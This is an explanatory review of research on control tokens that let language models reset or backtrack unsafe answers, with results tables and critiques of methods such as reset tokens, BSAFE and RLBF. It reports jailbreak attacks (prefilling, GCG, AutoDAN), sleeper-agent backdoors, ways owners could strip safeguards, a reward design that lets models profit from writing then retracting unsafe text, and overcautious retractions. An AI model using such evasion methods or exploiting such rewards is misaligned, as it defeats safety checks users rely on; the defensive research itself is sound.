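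Learned vectors are hard to audit because no one can read them. An inspector reading the instruction "don't discuss betting" can see that it leaves out lotteries, but would have to try requests to find the same gap in a vector. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps a human-written safety instruction fixed and trains extra vectors to follow it. People can still read the instruction, but not what the vectors add to it. Vectors are also specific to the model they were trained with, whereas an operator can give the same written instruction to any model.

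### Do the controls survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after adding safeguards, but there is little direct evidence on how this affects control tokens. In one of the few tests, the mathematics experiment by Maini and colleagues, tags added only during instruction tuning held up less well than tags from pretraining, though the comparison wasn't fully controlled.

MOSAIC's results all come from a frozen model. Fine-tuning that model would change the layers that process the vectors but not the vectors themselves, so they may stop working. Anyone who still had the data could train new ones with little compute. With refusal tokens, fine-tuning on ordinary answers would instead teach the model to skip the opening token, though software could still compare the probabilities of [refuse] and [respond] and insert the more probable one.

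Some evidence suggests that links between a token and a behaviour can last. Si and colleagues cite the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), models that learned to behave harmfully when the prompt contained a trigger such as a particular year. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Such persistence would help an operator keep a safe mode, but it would also make an unfiltered mode hard to remove.

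Another approach is to protect the tokens during later training. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) does this for ordinary words. It compares a safety-trained model with its base model on harmful questions, picks out the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains them during fine-tuning. Developers could perhaps protect a refusal token the same way, without having to search for it.

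## How can a reset token let a model take back an unsafe answer?

A model can write a reset token at any point in its answer, unlike the refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues, which come at the start, when the model has only the request to judge. If the text so far is unsafe, the model writes the reset token, and the surrounding software deletes that text and shows the user only what follows. In the main experiment, this cut the share of unsafe answers from 5.2% to 1.5% for one model and from 10.8% to 6.1% for another. Determined attackers could still often get unsafe answers.

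### Why a bad start tends to continue

A language model predicts each word partly from the words it has just written. In its training text, "Certainly! Here is a manifesto" is almost always followed by a manifesto. So once a model has begun to comply with a harmful request, it is usually most likely to keep complying, even if a different first word would have led to a refusal. Safety training often does little to prevent this because it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, as Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *BSAFE*.

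Users can phrase a harmful request in practically unlimited ways, while safety training covers a small sample, mostly in English, so Zhang and colleagues work on recovery as well as prevention. They also suspect that a model can judge an answer more easily once it has written part of it. For example, a request for a story about a chemist could lead to a harmless scene or to a usable recipe, and the first few sentences would show which.

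### SequenceMatch and its backspace token

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) had already given a model a way to delete text, but its purpose was to deal with small errors that add up. If each token has a probability ε of being one that good text would not contain, an answer of n tokens avoids all such errors with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, an answer of 500 tokens has a 61% chance of containing none. Ordinary training also never covers what to do after an error, so the model must continue from unfamiliar text.

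The backspace token deletes the one token before it, and the model can use it any number of times. To show the model how to use it, the training text includes randomly inserted tokens, each followed by a backspace and the correct continuation. The software also removes the deleted token from the model's context, so the model continues as if the error had never happened.

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with this token and a new loss that also uses text generated by the model. The model scored 0.91 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, compared with 0.85 for ordinary training. Adding the backspace to ordinary training without the new loss brought no gain (0.84). The full method also did best on arithmetic. When the researchers started four solutions with wrong digits, the model deleted them every time. In the printed results, it then reached the right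 answer in two of the four, although the caption gives the number as three.

### Teaching a model to reset

Zhang and colleagues simplified the idea. Their token, [RESET], withdraws the whole answer so far, and they assume that a model uses it at most once per answer. A single reset works with the SFT and DPO that developers already use, whereas Cundy and Ermon had to treat writing as a series of editing actions and train with a loss designed for that.

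Suppose a developer counts insults as unsafe, and a user asks for a rude birthday message to a colleague called Tom. The training data contain a good answer, "I'd rather not insult Tom, but here's a cheerful verse", and a bad one, "Tom, you're as dull as dishwater and half as useful." The method turns these two answers into training material in four steps.

1. Software cuts the bad answer at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, rates the part before the cut as unsafe. It might pass "Tom, you're" but flag "Tom, you're as dull as dishwater".
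2. The software adds [RESET] and the good answer after the flagged part.
3. SFT trains the model to write the token and the good answer, with the flagged part masked.
4. DPO trains it on pairs of answers that differ in whether and when they reset.

The classifier is meant to find a sensible place to cut the text. If the cut comes too early, the remaining text has no sign that the answer is unsafe for the model to learn from. If it comes too late, the model learns to waste tokens before resetting.

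With x for the request, u for the unsafe opening and y⁺ for the good answer, the SFT loss is

L = − log p([RESET], y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The first term trains the model to withdraw the insult, and the second trains it to give the good answer immediately. The masked insult u appears only as context.

DPO then uses two kinds of pair:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Needed reset | Tom, you're as dull as dishwater [RESET] I'd rather not insult Tom… | Tom, you're as dull as dishwater and half as useful. |
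| Needless reset | I'd rather not insult Tom, but here's a cheerful verse… | I'd rather not [RESET] Tom, you're as dull as dishwater… |

It may look risky to prefer an answer that contains an insult, but the mathematics of DPO removes most of the risk. DPO increases the margin

M = log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) )

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a copy from before DPO. In the first row, both answers begin with the same opening u. By the chain rule, its probability enters both terms equally and cancels, which leaves

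M = log( π([RESET], y⁺ | x, u) / π₀([RESET], y⁺ | x, u) ) − log( π(v | x, u) / π₀(v | x, u) )

with v for the rest of the insult. The pair therefore acts on the choice the model faces after the insult, between withdrawing it and carrying on. It doesn't directly make the insult more likely or less likely.

In the second kind of pair, the rejected answer moves from a safe opening to an unsafe ending, so the model can learn to avoid the ending without learning that the reset was needless. Neither kind of pair penalises a reset from one safe answer to another. Zhang and colleagues mention that developers could add a pair that does, but they left it out for simplicity.

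### From the model's text to the user's screen

Suppose the trained model gets the request about Tom and writes "Tom, you're as dull as". It now gives [RESET] a higher probability than "dishwater", so it writes the token and starts again. By the end, the model has produced this:

> Tom, you're as dull as [RESET] I'd rather not insult Tom, but here's a cheerful verse…

The software deletes everything up to and including the reset token and returns the rest, so the user reads an answer that begins "I'd rather not insult Tom". If the model resets more than once, which is rare, the software keeps only what follows the last token.

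The discarded words stay in the model's context until the answer is complete, unlike the deleted tokens in SequenceMatch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the first attempt in context can help the model write a safer second one. But the words are still there, so the protection depends on software to delete them, and anyone who runs the model without that step sees the insult too.

### Results on 1,033 harmful prompts

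The team trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, starting from versions without their developers' safety training. The data contained 12,260 pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a collection of general conversations, and 1,367 safety pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset, so about a tenth of it concerned safety. In early trials, an even split between general and safety data made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. The comparison models were trained on the same data without resets.

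The test set combined 1,033 prompts from four public collections of harmful requests. The software always chose the most probable next token, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

| Model and training | Unsafe without resets | Unsafe with resets | How often the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |
| Gemma, SFT only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
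| Gemma, SFT and DPO | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

After DPO, resets reduced the number of unsafe answers from about 54 to 15 for Llama and from about 112 to 63 for Gemma. Ordinary DPO on the same data made almost no difference, so the gain came from the reset training. On one set of 100 prompts, though, Gemma gave eight unsafe answers with resets and five without, a difference small enough to be chance.

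Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to select the training pairs, to choose where to cut the unsafe answers and to grade the results. They report no human check of the grades. Korbak and colleagues also used a single program for both shaping the training and grading the results.

### Why demonstrations were not enough

SFT alone hardly helped because the models almost never reset. Llama reset on about two of the 1,033 prompts, although about 50 of its answers were unsafe.

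The SFT-only models reset far more often when Zhang and colleagues tested them with prefilling, an attack in which someone else supplies the opening of the answer. Llama reset in 66.7% of cases and Gemma in 56.7%. The unsafe openings in the training data had also come from outside the models, so the models may have learned to react to that kind of text and not to their own. Similarly, in SequenceMatch, demonstrations of the backspace brought no gain without the new loss.

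After DPO, Llama reset too often instead. It reset on half the prompts, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only one in twenty. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these resets were false alarms. No training pair penalised resets like the one in one of their examples, where the model declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again at greater length.

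In another example, the model writes "Sure," and resets at once. The word itself isn't unsafe, so the model must have reacted to the request. This reset works as a slightly delayed refusal and doesn't support the idea that a model judges better once it has seen part of an answer. Testing that idea would require knowing how many resets withdrew unsafe text, which the study doesn't report.

### Two claims checked against the tables

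The preprint's abstract says Llama improved from 6.1% to 1.5%, making it four times safer. But in the results table, the Llama models used for comparison scored 5.3% after SFT and 5.2% after DPO. The table's 6.1% is Gemma's result with resets, so someone probably copied the wrong number into the abstract. By the table's figures, Llama became about three and a half times safer.

Zhang and colleagues presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, without correcting the error. The abstract in the proceedings still has 6.1%, and the table in the full text still has 5.2%.

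The second claim is that resets don't make the models less useful. The evidence is MT-Bench, a set of challenging questions that includes writing and mathematics. After DPO, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 with resets, but Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Gemma's score also fell with resets after SFT alone, from 5.05 to 4.88. The published version still includes both the claim and these figures.

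Gemma's loss may be noise, since Llama gained almost twice as much as Gemma lost, and there is no obvious reason why learning to withdraw unsafe text should improve a model's mathematics. The team also chose the training settings based on safety alone, so some drift in helpfulness would be unsurprising. The scores have no error margins, so it is fairer to say that the study found no consistent loss than that there was no loss. The team didn't test harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a model that resets so readily seems most likely to make mistakes.

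### Asking the same thing ten times

The models gave more unsafe answers when the software drew each token at random, as many services do, instead of always taking the likeliest one, but resets made the increase smaller. With one random answer per prompt, the share of unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% for Llama without resets and from 1.5% to 2.8% with them. For Gemma, it rose from 10.8% to 25.2% without resets and from 6.1% to 7.6% with them.

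Resets probably help because the model gets many chances to discard an unsafe answer that it sampled by chance. Zhang and colleagues compare the reset token to a classifier that runs after every word. If unsafe text has a 5% chance of triggering a reset at each token, 50 tokens of it pass without a reset only about 8% of the time. An ordinary model can't discard what it has written, and each unsafe word makes the next more likely.

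A provider could instead generate two answers from a model without resets and show the safer one. This takes roughly twice the computation, and the chosen answers were still less safe than single answers from models with resets.

A malicious user can turn repetition the other way and keep asking until one answer is unsafe. These are the shares of prompts for which at least one of ten answers was unsafe:

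| Model | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 16% |
| Gemma | over 80% | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues call the models with resets "asymptotically" safer, meaning their unsafe rates grow much more slowly with the number of attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show whether that holds in the long run. If every prompt carried the same risk, a user would have an even chance of getting an unsafe answer after four or five attempts on Llama without resets and after about 25 with them. The user would need about five times as many attempts with resets, but would still eventually get an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this level of safety falls well short of what users expect.

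### What a reset costs

Resets slow the model down because everything it wrote before the reset is discarded. On the harmful test prompts, users of the Llama model would have waited an extra second on average for the first word of the final answer, and the system produced about 12% fewer usable tokens per second. On ordinary conversations, the model reset so rarely that the output rate hardly changed and the added delay was small.

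For ordinary use, a model must very rarely reset needlessly. If it had a 0.3% chance of doing so at each token, it would interrupt 45% of harmless 200-token answers. The finding that these models almost never reset on ordinary requests is therefore important, even if they reset too often on harmful ones.

The operator can adjust the balance between safety and efficiency with a logit bias on [RESET]. A bias of −5 removed most of the lost output and delay, while safety stayed about the same. More negative values made the model steadily less safe, and at −20 it gave about twice as many unsafe answers as without a bias. A positive bias didn't help, since the model already reset often.

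A bias of −20 cuts a probability of 99.9% to about two in a million, so resets should have almost disappeared. Yet doubling the 1.5% rate gives 3%, which is still below the 5.2% of the model that never learned to reset. Perhaps the training also made the model's first attempts safer, in which case the token accounts for only part of the improvement.

The delay in a live chat may also be longer than the extra second. Most chat services show words as the model writes them, but a reset can come at any point before the answer ends. A provider would have to either hold back the text for a while or remove some of it from the screen after a reset, when users might already have read the unsafe part.

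### How well do resets hold up under attack?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how the models fared against people who actively try to defeat their safeguards. They used three existing attacks and a fourth, the adaptive attack, that they designed specifically to prevent resets. These are the attack success rates after DPO:

| Attack | Llama without resets | Llama with resets | Gemma without resets | Gemma with resets |
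|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Adaptive | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

Resets lowered every rate, although neither model had trained on attacks. Resets helped most against prefilling, the attack most like the training examples. After SFT alone, they clearly helped against prefilling but helped little or not at all against GCG and the adaptive attack.

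AutoDAN does not take resets into account, yet it succeeded more often on both models than the adaptive attack, which should have been the hardest test. On Gemma, even GCG did better than the adaptive attack. The low success rates in that row may therefore reflect a weak attack more than a strong defence, and a better adaptive attack might succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues read the result more favourably and call backtracking remarkably resistant to this attack. They argue that resets are hard to suppress because the model can trigger one at any token, and that a longer search by the attacker makes little difference. They nevertheless write that all the models they tested, including those with resets, are "far from providing adequate adversarial robustness", and they suggest adding attacks to the training.

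More simply, as Zhang and colleagues note, a provider could discard the second attempt as well and return a fixed refusal. Under AutoDAN, Llama reset in 84.5% of cases, yet 37% of the attacks succeeded. Since only 15.5% of cases had no reset, the model must have withdrawn its first answer and written another unsafe one in at least 21.5%. On the ordinary test prompts, though, the second attempts were almost always safe. A fixed refusal after every reset would have cut AutoDAN's success rate against Llama to 15.5% at most, but users would have received an unhelpful reply after every false alarm.

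All these figures are for an attacker who can study the model's weights but has to use the model through the provider's software, and who can't put [RESET] into a prompt or change its probability. BSAFE assumes the same restrictions for its own tokens. A provider can enforce them by stripping the token from user input and excluding it from any logit-bias setting that users control. Nobody can enforce them on a downloaded copy, because its owner can block the token, read the discarded text or fine-tune the safeguards away.

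### Learning from the model's own mistakes

The weak results of SFT suggest that a model needs practice with its own unsafe text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a separate team despite the shared name, argue this in *Self-ReSET* about models that reason at length before they answer. They hold that fixed examples of recovery, including those built around special tokens, cover only a few of the ways a model can go wrong. Such examples also go out of date, because the model's typical mistakes change during training.

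The method collects the mistakes during training. A classifier rates the model's reasoning token by token. After two unsafe ratings in a row, software cuts the reasoning at the first and stores the opening. The model later has to continue from there. If the request was harmful, reinforcement learning rewards the model for ending with a safe answer. If the request was harmless, the answer must be safe and also not a refusal. New openings replace the oldest ones in the store, so the model practices on mistakes close to those it currently makes.

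Self-ReSET trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and reported better resistance to attacks, especially unfamiliar ones, with little loss of general ability. The model changes course in its reasoning without using a control token or deleting anything, so a provider who wants to keep the unsafe part from users still has to hide it.

Practice of this kind could make resets more accurate, but a full reset would still discard the useful parts of a long answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. A reset at that point discards all the code along with the comment.

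## Can a model retract only the unsafe part of an answer?

A model can learn to withdraw one bad passage and keep the rest of its answer. Sel and colleagues have tried this in two ways. In BSAFE (backtracking for safety), the model copies out the unsafe passage and then writes a replacement. In their later method, reinforcement learning with backtracking feedback (RLBF), the model writes a token that gives the number of tokens to delete. RLBF cut the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from 24–28% to 1–2%. About three quarters of the improvement came from deleting unsafe text and the rest from writing less of it, according to a test that separated the two effects.

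### What a reset wastes

Suppose a model has written 800 tokens of a 1,000-token answer and then writes a 20-token insult. A [RESET] token discards all 820 tokens, and the model starts again and writes the full 1,000. Counting the reset, it has written 1,821 tokens to deliver 1,000, and the second attempt can go wrong too.

Many slips also don't require the model to restart its answer. Sel and colleagues distinguish harmful requests, which a model should refuse, from harmless requests that the model answers with something offensive. In one of their examples, an answer about good leadership contains the sentence "He is smart and confident." Changing "he" to "they" fixes the problem, and the rest of the answer can stay.

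### BSAFE: copy, replace, continue

A BSAFE model marks the unsafe passage by repeating it between two special tokens. Here is an invented example in which a user asks how to fix a frozen program:

> Save the file, you idiot [BACKTRACK-toxicity], you idiot [REPLACE-toxicity] and restart.

The first token marks the start of a correction, the copied words show what to remove, and the second token introduces the replacement. The user should end up with "Save the file and restart."

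Each safety policy has its own pair of tokens, so an operator can use a logit bias to make one kind of correction more or less frequent. In an example from Sel and colleagues, a medical researcher studying what a model knows about medicine could switch off the policy against medical information. Llama and Gemma models come with spare vocabulary entries, so developers can add such tokens without enlarging the vocabulary.

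For training data, the team had Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers. The answers begin normally, then turn harmful, and include a safe replacement for each harmful part. The team then tested BSAFE with prefilling attacks. On 100 of their own examples, where the supplied text turns toxic partway through, the attack succeeded in 52% of cases against the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, 45% against a version trained to reset and 9% against BSAFE. These examples resemble BSAFE's training data, which probably widened its lead over the reset version. But BSAFE also did well on HEx-PHI, a public set of 300 harmful requests, where prefilling succeeded 61–77% of the time against four instruction-tuned models and 5–6% of the time against their BSAFE versions.

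BSAFE barely changed scores on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH. This is weak evidence that it does no harm, because BSAFE's training data included the training questions from both tests.

The special tokens can also help protect a model during later fine-tuning. Wherever the original BSAFE model gives its backtracking tokens more than 1% probability in the new training text, training keeps the new model's probabilities for those tokens close to the original's. At other positions, the model learns from the text as usual. Sel and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples. Prefilling on HEx-PHI then succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% under an earlier method that protects only the first few tokens of an answer. A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this training loss, but it doesn't protect a downloaded copy,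 because the owner can choose any loss.

### Counting back instead of copying

Repeating the unsafe passage takes time and produces more unsafe text. In RLBF, which Sel and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, the model instead writes a token for the category of violation and then [BACKTRACK_BY_X], where X is a number. Software called an output handler then deletes the X tokens before the command.

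Counting every word, comma and control token as one token, a model might write these ten:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | the | file | , | you | idiot | [TOXIC] | [BACKTRACK_BY_3] | and | restart |

The handler removes tokens 4 to 6 along with the two control tokens, and the user reads "Save the file and restart". A wrong count would leave a broken sentence, such as "Save the file, you and restart" if X were 1 or "Save the and restart" if X were 4.

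For the 1,000-token answer with a 20-token insult, the three methods would need these amounts of text:

| Method | Tokens written | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 1,821 | 821 |
| BSAFE | 1,042 | 42 |
| Backtrack by X | 1,022 | 22 |

Almost all of the saving comes from keeping the safe part of the answer, which BSAFE already did. Counting saves only about the length of the violation further. Its more important advantage may be that the model no longer has to repeat the insult.

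### Planting violations in good answers

Sel and colleagues also replaced BSAFE's training data, because it had made the model's answers worse. When Gemini 2.0 compared answers to ordinary user questions, it preferred the model trained on BSAFE's data in only 28.2% of cases and the standard instruction-tuned model in 71.8%. BSAFE's mathematics scores had given no hint of this. The new procedure, BSAFE+, starts from good answers and damages them:

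1. The model that will undergo training answers a question from a chat dataset.
2. A language model continues part of that answer with a harmful passage that fits the context. Its instructions list 18 categories, from hate speech to finance, and ask for subtle violations.
3. Software counts the tokens in the passage, plus any words just before it that belong to the violation. This gives X.
4. The training target is the category token, the backtrack token and the rest of the original good answer, with small changes if the text needs them to read smoothly.

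The team therefore knows exactly where the violation begins and has a good continuation in the model's own style. With this data, Gemini 2.0's comparison was almost even, at 49.4% to 50.6%.

The loss that the team prints for this stage is puzzling, though. With p for the request and r₁ and r₂ for the parts of the good answer before and after the planted passage, it amounts to

L = − log p([CATEGORY], [BACKTRACK_BY_X], r₂ | p, r₁)

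The planted passage v appears nowhere. Taken literally, this would train a model to read a good opening and then delete the last X tokens of it. Zhang and colleagues' loss for the reset token avoids the problem by putting the unsafe text behind the bar, as context. The corresponding term here would be

L = − log p([CATEGORY], [BACKTRACK_BY_X], r₂ | p, r₁, v)

The real training examples probably contained v, since the finished models reliably retract planted passages and keep their scores on ordinary tests. But outsiders can't confirm this, because the appendix includes only the prompts for the harmful passages and the critic, and the team submitted the paper without its code.

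### Rewards for clean answers and good corrections

In the second stage of RLBF, the model writes whole answers and a separate language model, the critic, looks for violations in them. Each answer earns one of these rewards:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a clean answer without backtracking | +1 |
| Wrote a violation and left it in | −1 |
| Retracted text that was not a violation | −0.5 |
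| Retracted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted a violation, but the rest was unsafe, incoherent or useless | −0.2 |

The loss also includes the BSAFE+ examples so that the model doesn't forget how to backtrack.

The penalty of −0.5 addresses the reset models' tendency to reset too often. Suppose that nine out of ten corrections succeed, and that the model estimates a probability P that a passage is a violation. If the rest of the answer is clean, the expected reward is 0.88P − 0.5(1 − P) for retracting the passage and 1 − 2P for leaving it in. Retracting has the higher expected reward when P is above about 44%, so the model shouldn't retract text on a slight suspicion.

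A violation followed by a good correction, however, earns exactly as much as an answer that was clean from the start. If a share q of corrections succeed, the expected reward after retracting a real violation is

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−0.2) = 1.2q − 0.2

This is 0.88 when q is 90% and 0.988 when q is 99%. The better the model gets at correcting itself, the less reward it loses by writing something unsafe first. Sel and colleagues say that the rewards encourage the model to write safe text directly, but this is true only if corrections sometimes fail. They also mention an extra penalty for repeating violations from the BSAFE+ data, but it wouldn't cover new violations. A reward of 0.9 for a corrected answer would keep a small preference for text that is safe from the start, while still making correction far better than leaving the violation in.

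The reward of −0.2 has a similar problem. If the model retracts one unsafe passage and writes another, the user still gets unsafe text, but the model loses only 0.2 points instead of the full point it would have lost without the retraction. It gets the same −0.2 for a useless but harmless correction, which is a much smaller failure.

### Did the model become safer, or better at deleting?

Sel and colleagues trained five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They tested them on harmful queries from LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and with several attacks. In middle filling, the attack places harmful text partway through an answer. The comparison includes models that went through reinforcement learning without any backtracking. These are the attack success rates:

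| Test | Instruction-tuned | RL, no backtracking | BSAFE+ | RLBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LMSYS queries | 24–28% | 22–25% | 14–17% | 1–2% |
| LMSYS with middle filling | 68–81% | 61–72% | 3–6% | 3–7% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 38.3% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Altered sampling settings on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 51.7% | 5.0% | 3.7% |

On the last two tests, RLBF also beat Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity when it is about to write something harmful. The rates for Circuit Breakers were 13.4% and 12.4%.

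Reinforcement learning made little difference to middle filling, where supervised training already worked well, but it made a large difference to ordinary harmful queries, where the unsafe text is the model's own. Zhang and colleagues' reset models also had trouble withdrawing their own unsafe text after SFT.

One clue to why comes from *Reviser* (2026), whose models write with editing commands, including one that deletes a token. They learned to use it from text with planted mistakes. When the researchers planted new mistakes, the models deleted an accidental repetition of the previous token about 86% of the time. They deleted a plausible wrong word, sampled from GPT-2, only 5% of the time, and a correct word 4% of the time. The models had apparently learned to detect text that was out of place. A model's own mistakes are plausible by its own estimates, since it gave them a high enough probability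 to write them.

RLBF's lead over BSAFE+ may be only partly due to reinforcement learning. Sel and colleagues suggest that the simpler command also helped, which implies that the BSAFE+ models still used the older copy-and-replace format. If so, the models differed in both training method and command format.

The team also took a finished RLBF model and blocked some or all of its backtracking. On the LMSYS queries, the results were as follows:

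| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 24% |
| RLBF, all backtracking blocked | 18% |
| RLBF, backtracking blocked only in the middle of answers | 7% |
| RLBF | 1% |

Without its backtrack tokens, the model gave unsafe answers to 18% of the queries, so its first drafts had improved only modestly from the starting rate of 24%. One would expect this from rewards that treat a corrected violation like a clean answer. Anyone who can block the tokens therefore gets a model not much safer than the original.

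The third row is evidence about whether partial retraction is necessary. Backtracking outside the middle of answers, presumably mostly near the start, lowered the rate from 18% to 7%, and backtracking in the middle lowered it by another 6 points. A full reset near the start of an answer discards little text, so it might provide much of the same benefit on harmful requests. Partial retraction should matter more for long answers to harmless requests, which this experiment didn't cover.

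### Unchanged scores and a broad idea of harm

RLBF changed the scores of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B by at most 0.3 points on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Llama 3 8B, for instance, went from 66.3% to 66.6% on MMLU and stayed at 63.1% on GSM8K. The models evidently don't backtrack when they solve mathematics problems. But BSAFE had also kept its mathematics scores while its ordinary answers got much worse, so such tests can miss a loss of quality. The near-even comparison of ordinary answers, 49.4% to 50.6%, applies only to the BSAFE+ data, not to the later reinforcement learning.

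Needless retractions seem most likely in answers about health, politics or the law, because the critic's instructions define violations broadly. In one example from those instructions, which Sel and colleagues print, the assistant describes a nurse's work and calls the nurse "she", which the critic should mark as a violation and change to "they". In another, the assistant suggests putting old batteries in the household rubbish. Correcting the battery advice is useful, but treating the pronoun as a safety violation will seem excessive to many users. The model learns whatever standard the critic applies, just as the "good" tag came to reflect its scorer's judgment. Separate category tokens help somewhat, since an operator can turn down the categories that cause needless retractions.

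### Text that the user has already seen

Sel and colleagues propose that the handler keep a small buffer so it can delete unsafe text before the user sees it. The buffer must hold at least as many tokens as the largest X to guarantee that no retracted text appears. If it is smaller, the user may see the start of a violation appear and then vanish. At 50 tokens per second, a 20-token buffer delays the text by 0.4 seconds and a 200-token buffer delays it by four seconds.

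The training data could make this worse. If the examples place the backtrack command after the whole planted passage, as the description suggests, the model may learn to finish an offensive paragraph before withdrawing it. A model trained on Zhang and colleagues' examples, which end soon after the text becomes unsafe, learns to stop earlier.

As with the reset token, the retracted words stay in the model's context. This saves computation, but the unsafe words can influence what the model writes next.

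*SafeRI* (2026) tries to redirect models that take both images and text before they write anything unsafe. Each training example cuts off an answer just before the first clearly risky token, then adds a phrase such as "I should stop here" and a safe ending. A small component estimates the risk as the model writes and switches on the correction from the next token. If the correction starts in time, nothing needs to be deleted, but the method can't remove words the model has already written.

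Diffusion language models, which fill in a row of masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right, can remove unsafe words altogether. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small classifier checks the first block of text. If the block looks unsafe, software masks the suspect positions again and the model refills them, which also removes the unsafe text from the context. The check runs only once, after the first block, so it would miss an insult near the end of a long answer.

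### Does backtracking help with reasoning errors?

Models tend to build on a wrong step in a calculation, just as they tend to build on an unsafe sentence. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model writes a [BACK] token after an incorrect step and then corrects only that step. More recent experiments suggest that such tokens help, though often for an unexpected reason.

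*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used the Countdown puzzle, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Half of the 500,000 training examples showed correct solutions, and the other half showed a correct beginning followed by a wrong step and a backtrack token. The wrong step stays in the input, but the loss masks it as a target, so the model is not trained to produce it. The printed RLBF formula seems to lack this masking term.

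When the trained model solves a puzzle, it writes N attempts in parallel. Software takes some of the attempts that contain a backtrack token, removes the last step and lets the model try again, for b rounds. It then picks the attempt to which the model assigns the highest probability per token. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B on new puzzles with familiar targets:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
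|---|---|
| SFT on correct solutions, one attempt | 28.6% |
| SFT with backtracking examples, one attempt | 28.9% |
| 32 attempts, no stepping back (b = 0) | 70.7% |
| 32 attempts, one round of stepping back (b = 1) | 73.5% |

About 42 of the 45 points of improvement came without any stepping back. Yang and colleagues conclude that the token works by marking the attempts that have gone wrong, so the software can choose among the others. Choosing among 32 attempts with a separate reward model solved only 25.6% of the puzzles, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result. Further rounds of stepping back added little because the model's later attempts became too similar to one another. The 3-billion-parameter version did worse than the smaller one, at 64.1%, so it is unclear how well the method would work in large models.

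*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit in a task that is hard to solve without going back. The model must find a path through a network of nodes but is shown only the exits from its current node, so a reasonable move may lead to a dead end several moves later. Its backtrack command names the earlier node to return to. A Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters reached the goal in 3.8% of cases after training on successful paths alone, and in 76.5% after training that included its own failed paths with the right point of return for each. About half of its backtracks went to exactly the right node.

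The same training produced smaller gains on other tasks, raising the solution rate from 65% to 82% on 4×4 Sudoku and from 29% to 50% on Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning task. Across three runs, the model solved nearly 700 Blocksworld tasks that the comparison model did not, but backtracking contributed to only a little over 11% of those. In Sudoku, training longer on failed paths usually improved the backtracks but reduced the number of puzzles solved.

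Beresnev and colleagues' software cuts the failed attempt out of the model's context, which the RLBF handler does not do. The model could then make the same mistake again, so the software leaves a short note of what went wrong, and these notes considerably improved results in Sudoku. A similar note might also work for safety, since it could record that the model had just retracted an insult without repeating the insult.

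Puzzles are easier to check than safety because a program can verify every move exactly and identify dead ends. The RLBF critic has no exact test for whether calling a nurse "she" is a violation. Beresnev and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to ordinary text, where such checks are weaker or come too late.

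## Does a tag act through its meaning or through mere association?

The backtrack token could have had any name, because it works only because it consistently follows a mistake in the training examples. Other tags consist of ordinary words that affect the model before any new training, such as the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." A tag can act through associations from earlier training, which amount to its meaning for the model, or through associations the model forms while training on the tagged text. When developers train with a tag and then remove it, experiments suggest that a meaningful tag gives them more control over which behaviour disappears with it. But an irrelevant tag can also suppress some of what the model learned, and the suppressed behaviour can return in contexts that merely resemble the tag.

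### Tags that name a source

An arbitrary symbol can help a model store knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which seven eighths of the training data was junk. When the junk looked like random facts, the model stored much less useful knowledge per parameter unless training went on far longer. Adding a special token in front of the useful texts made up for part of the loss. With the token, the model stored about as much per parameter after 300 exposures to the useful data as a model trained without junk did after 100. The token had no earlier meaning, and nothing in the data explained that it marked the useful texts, so it acted through association.

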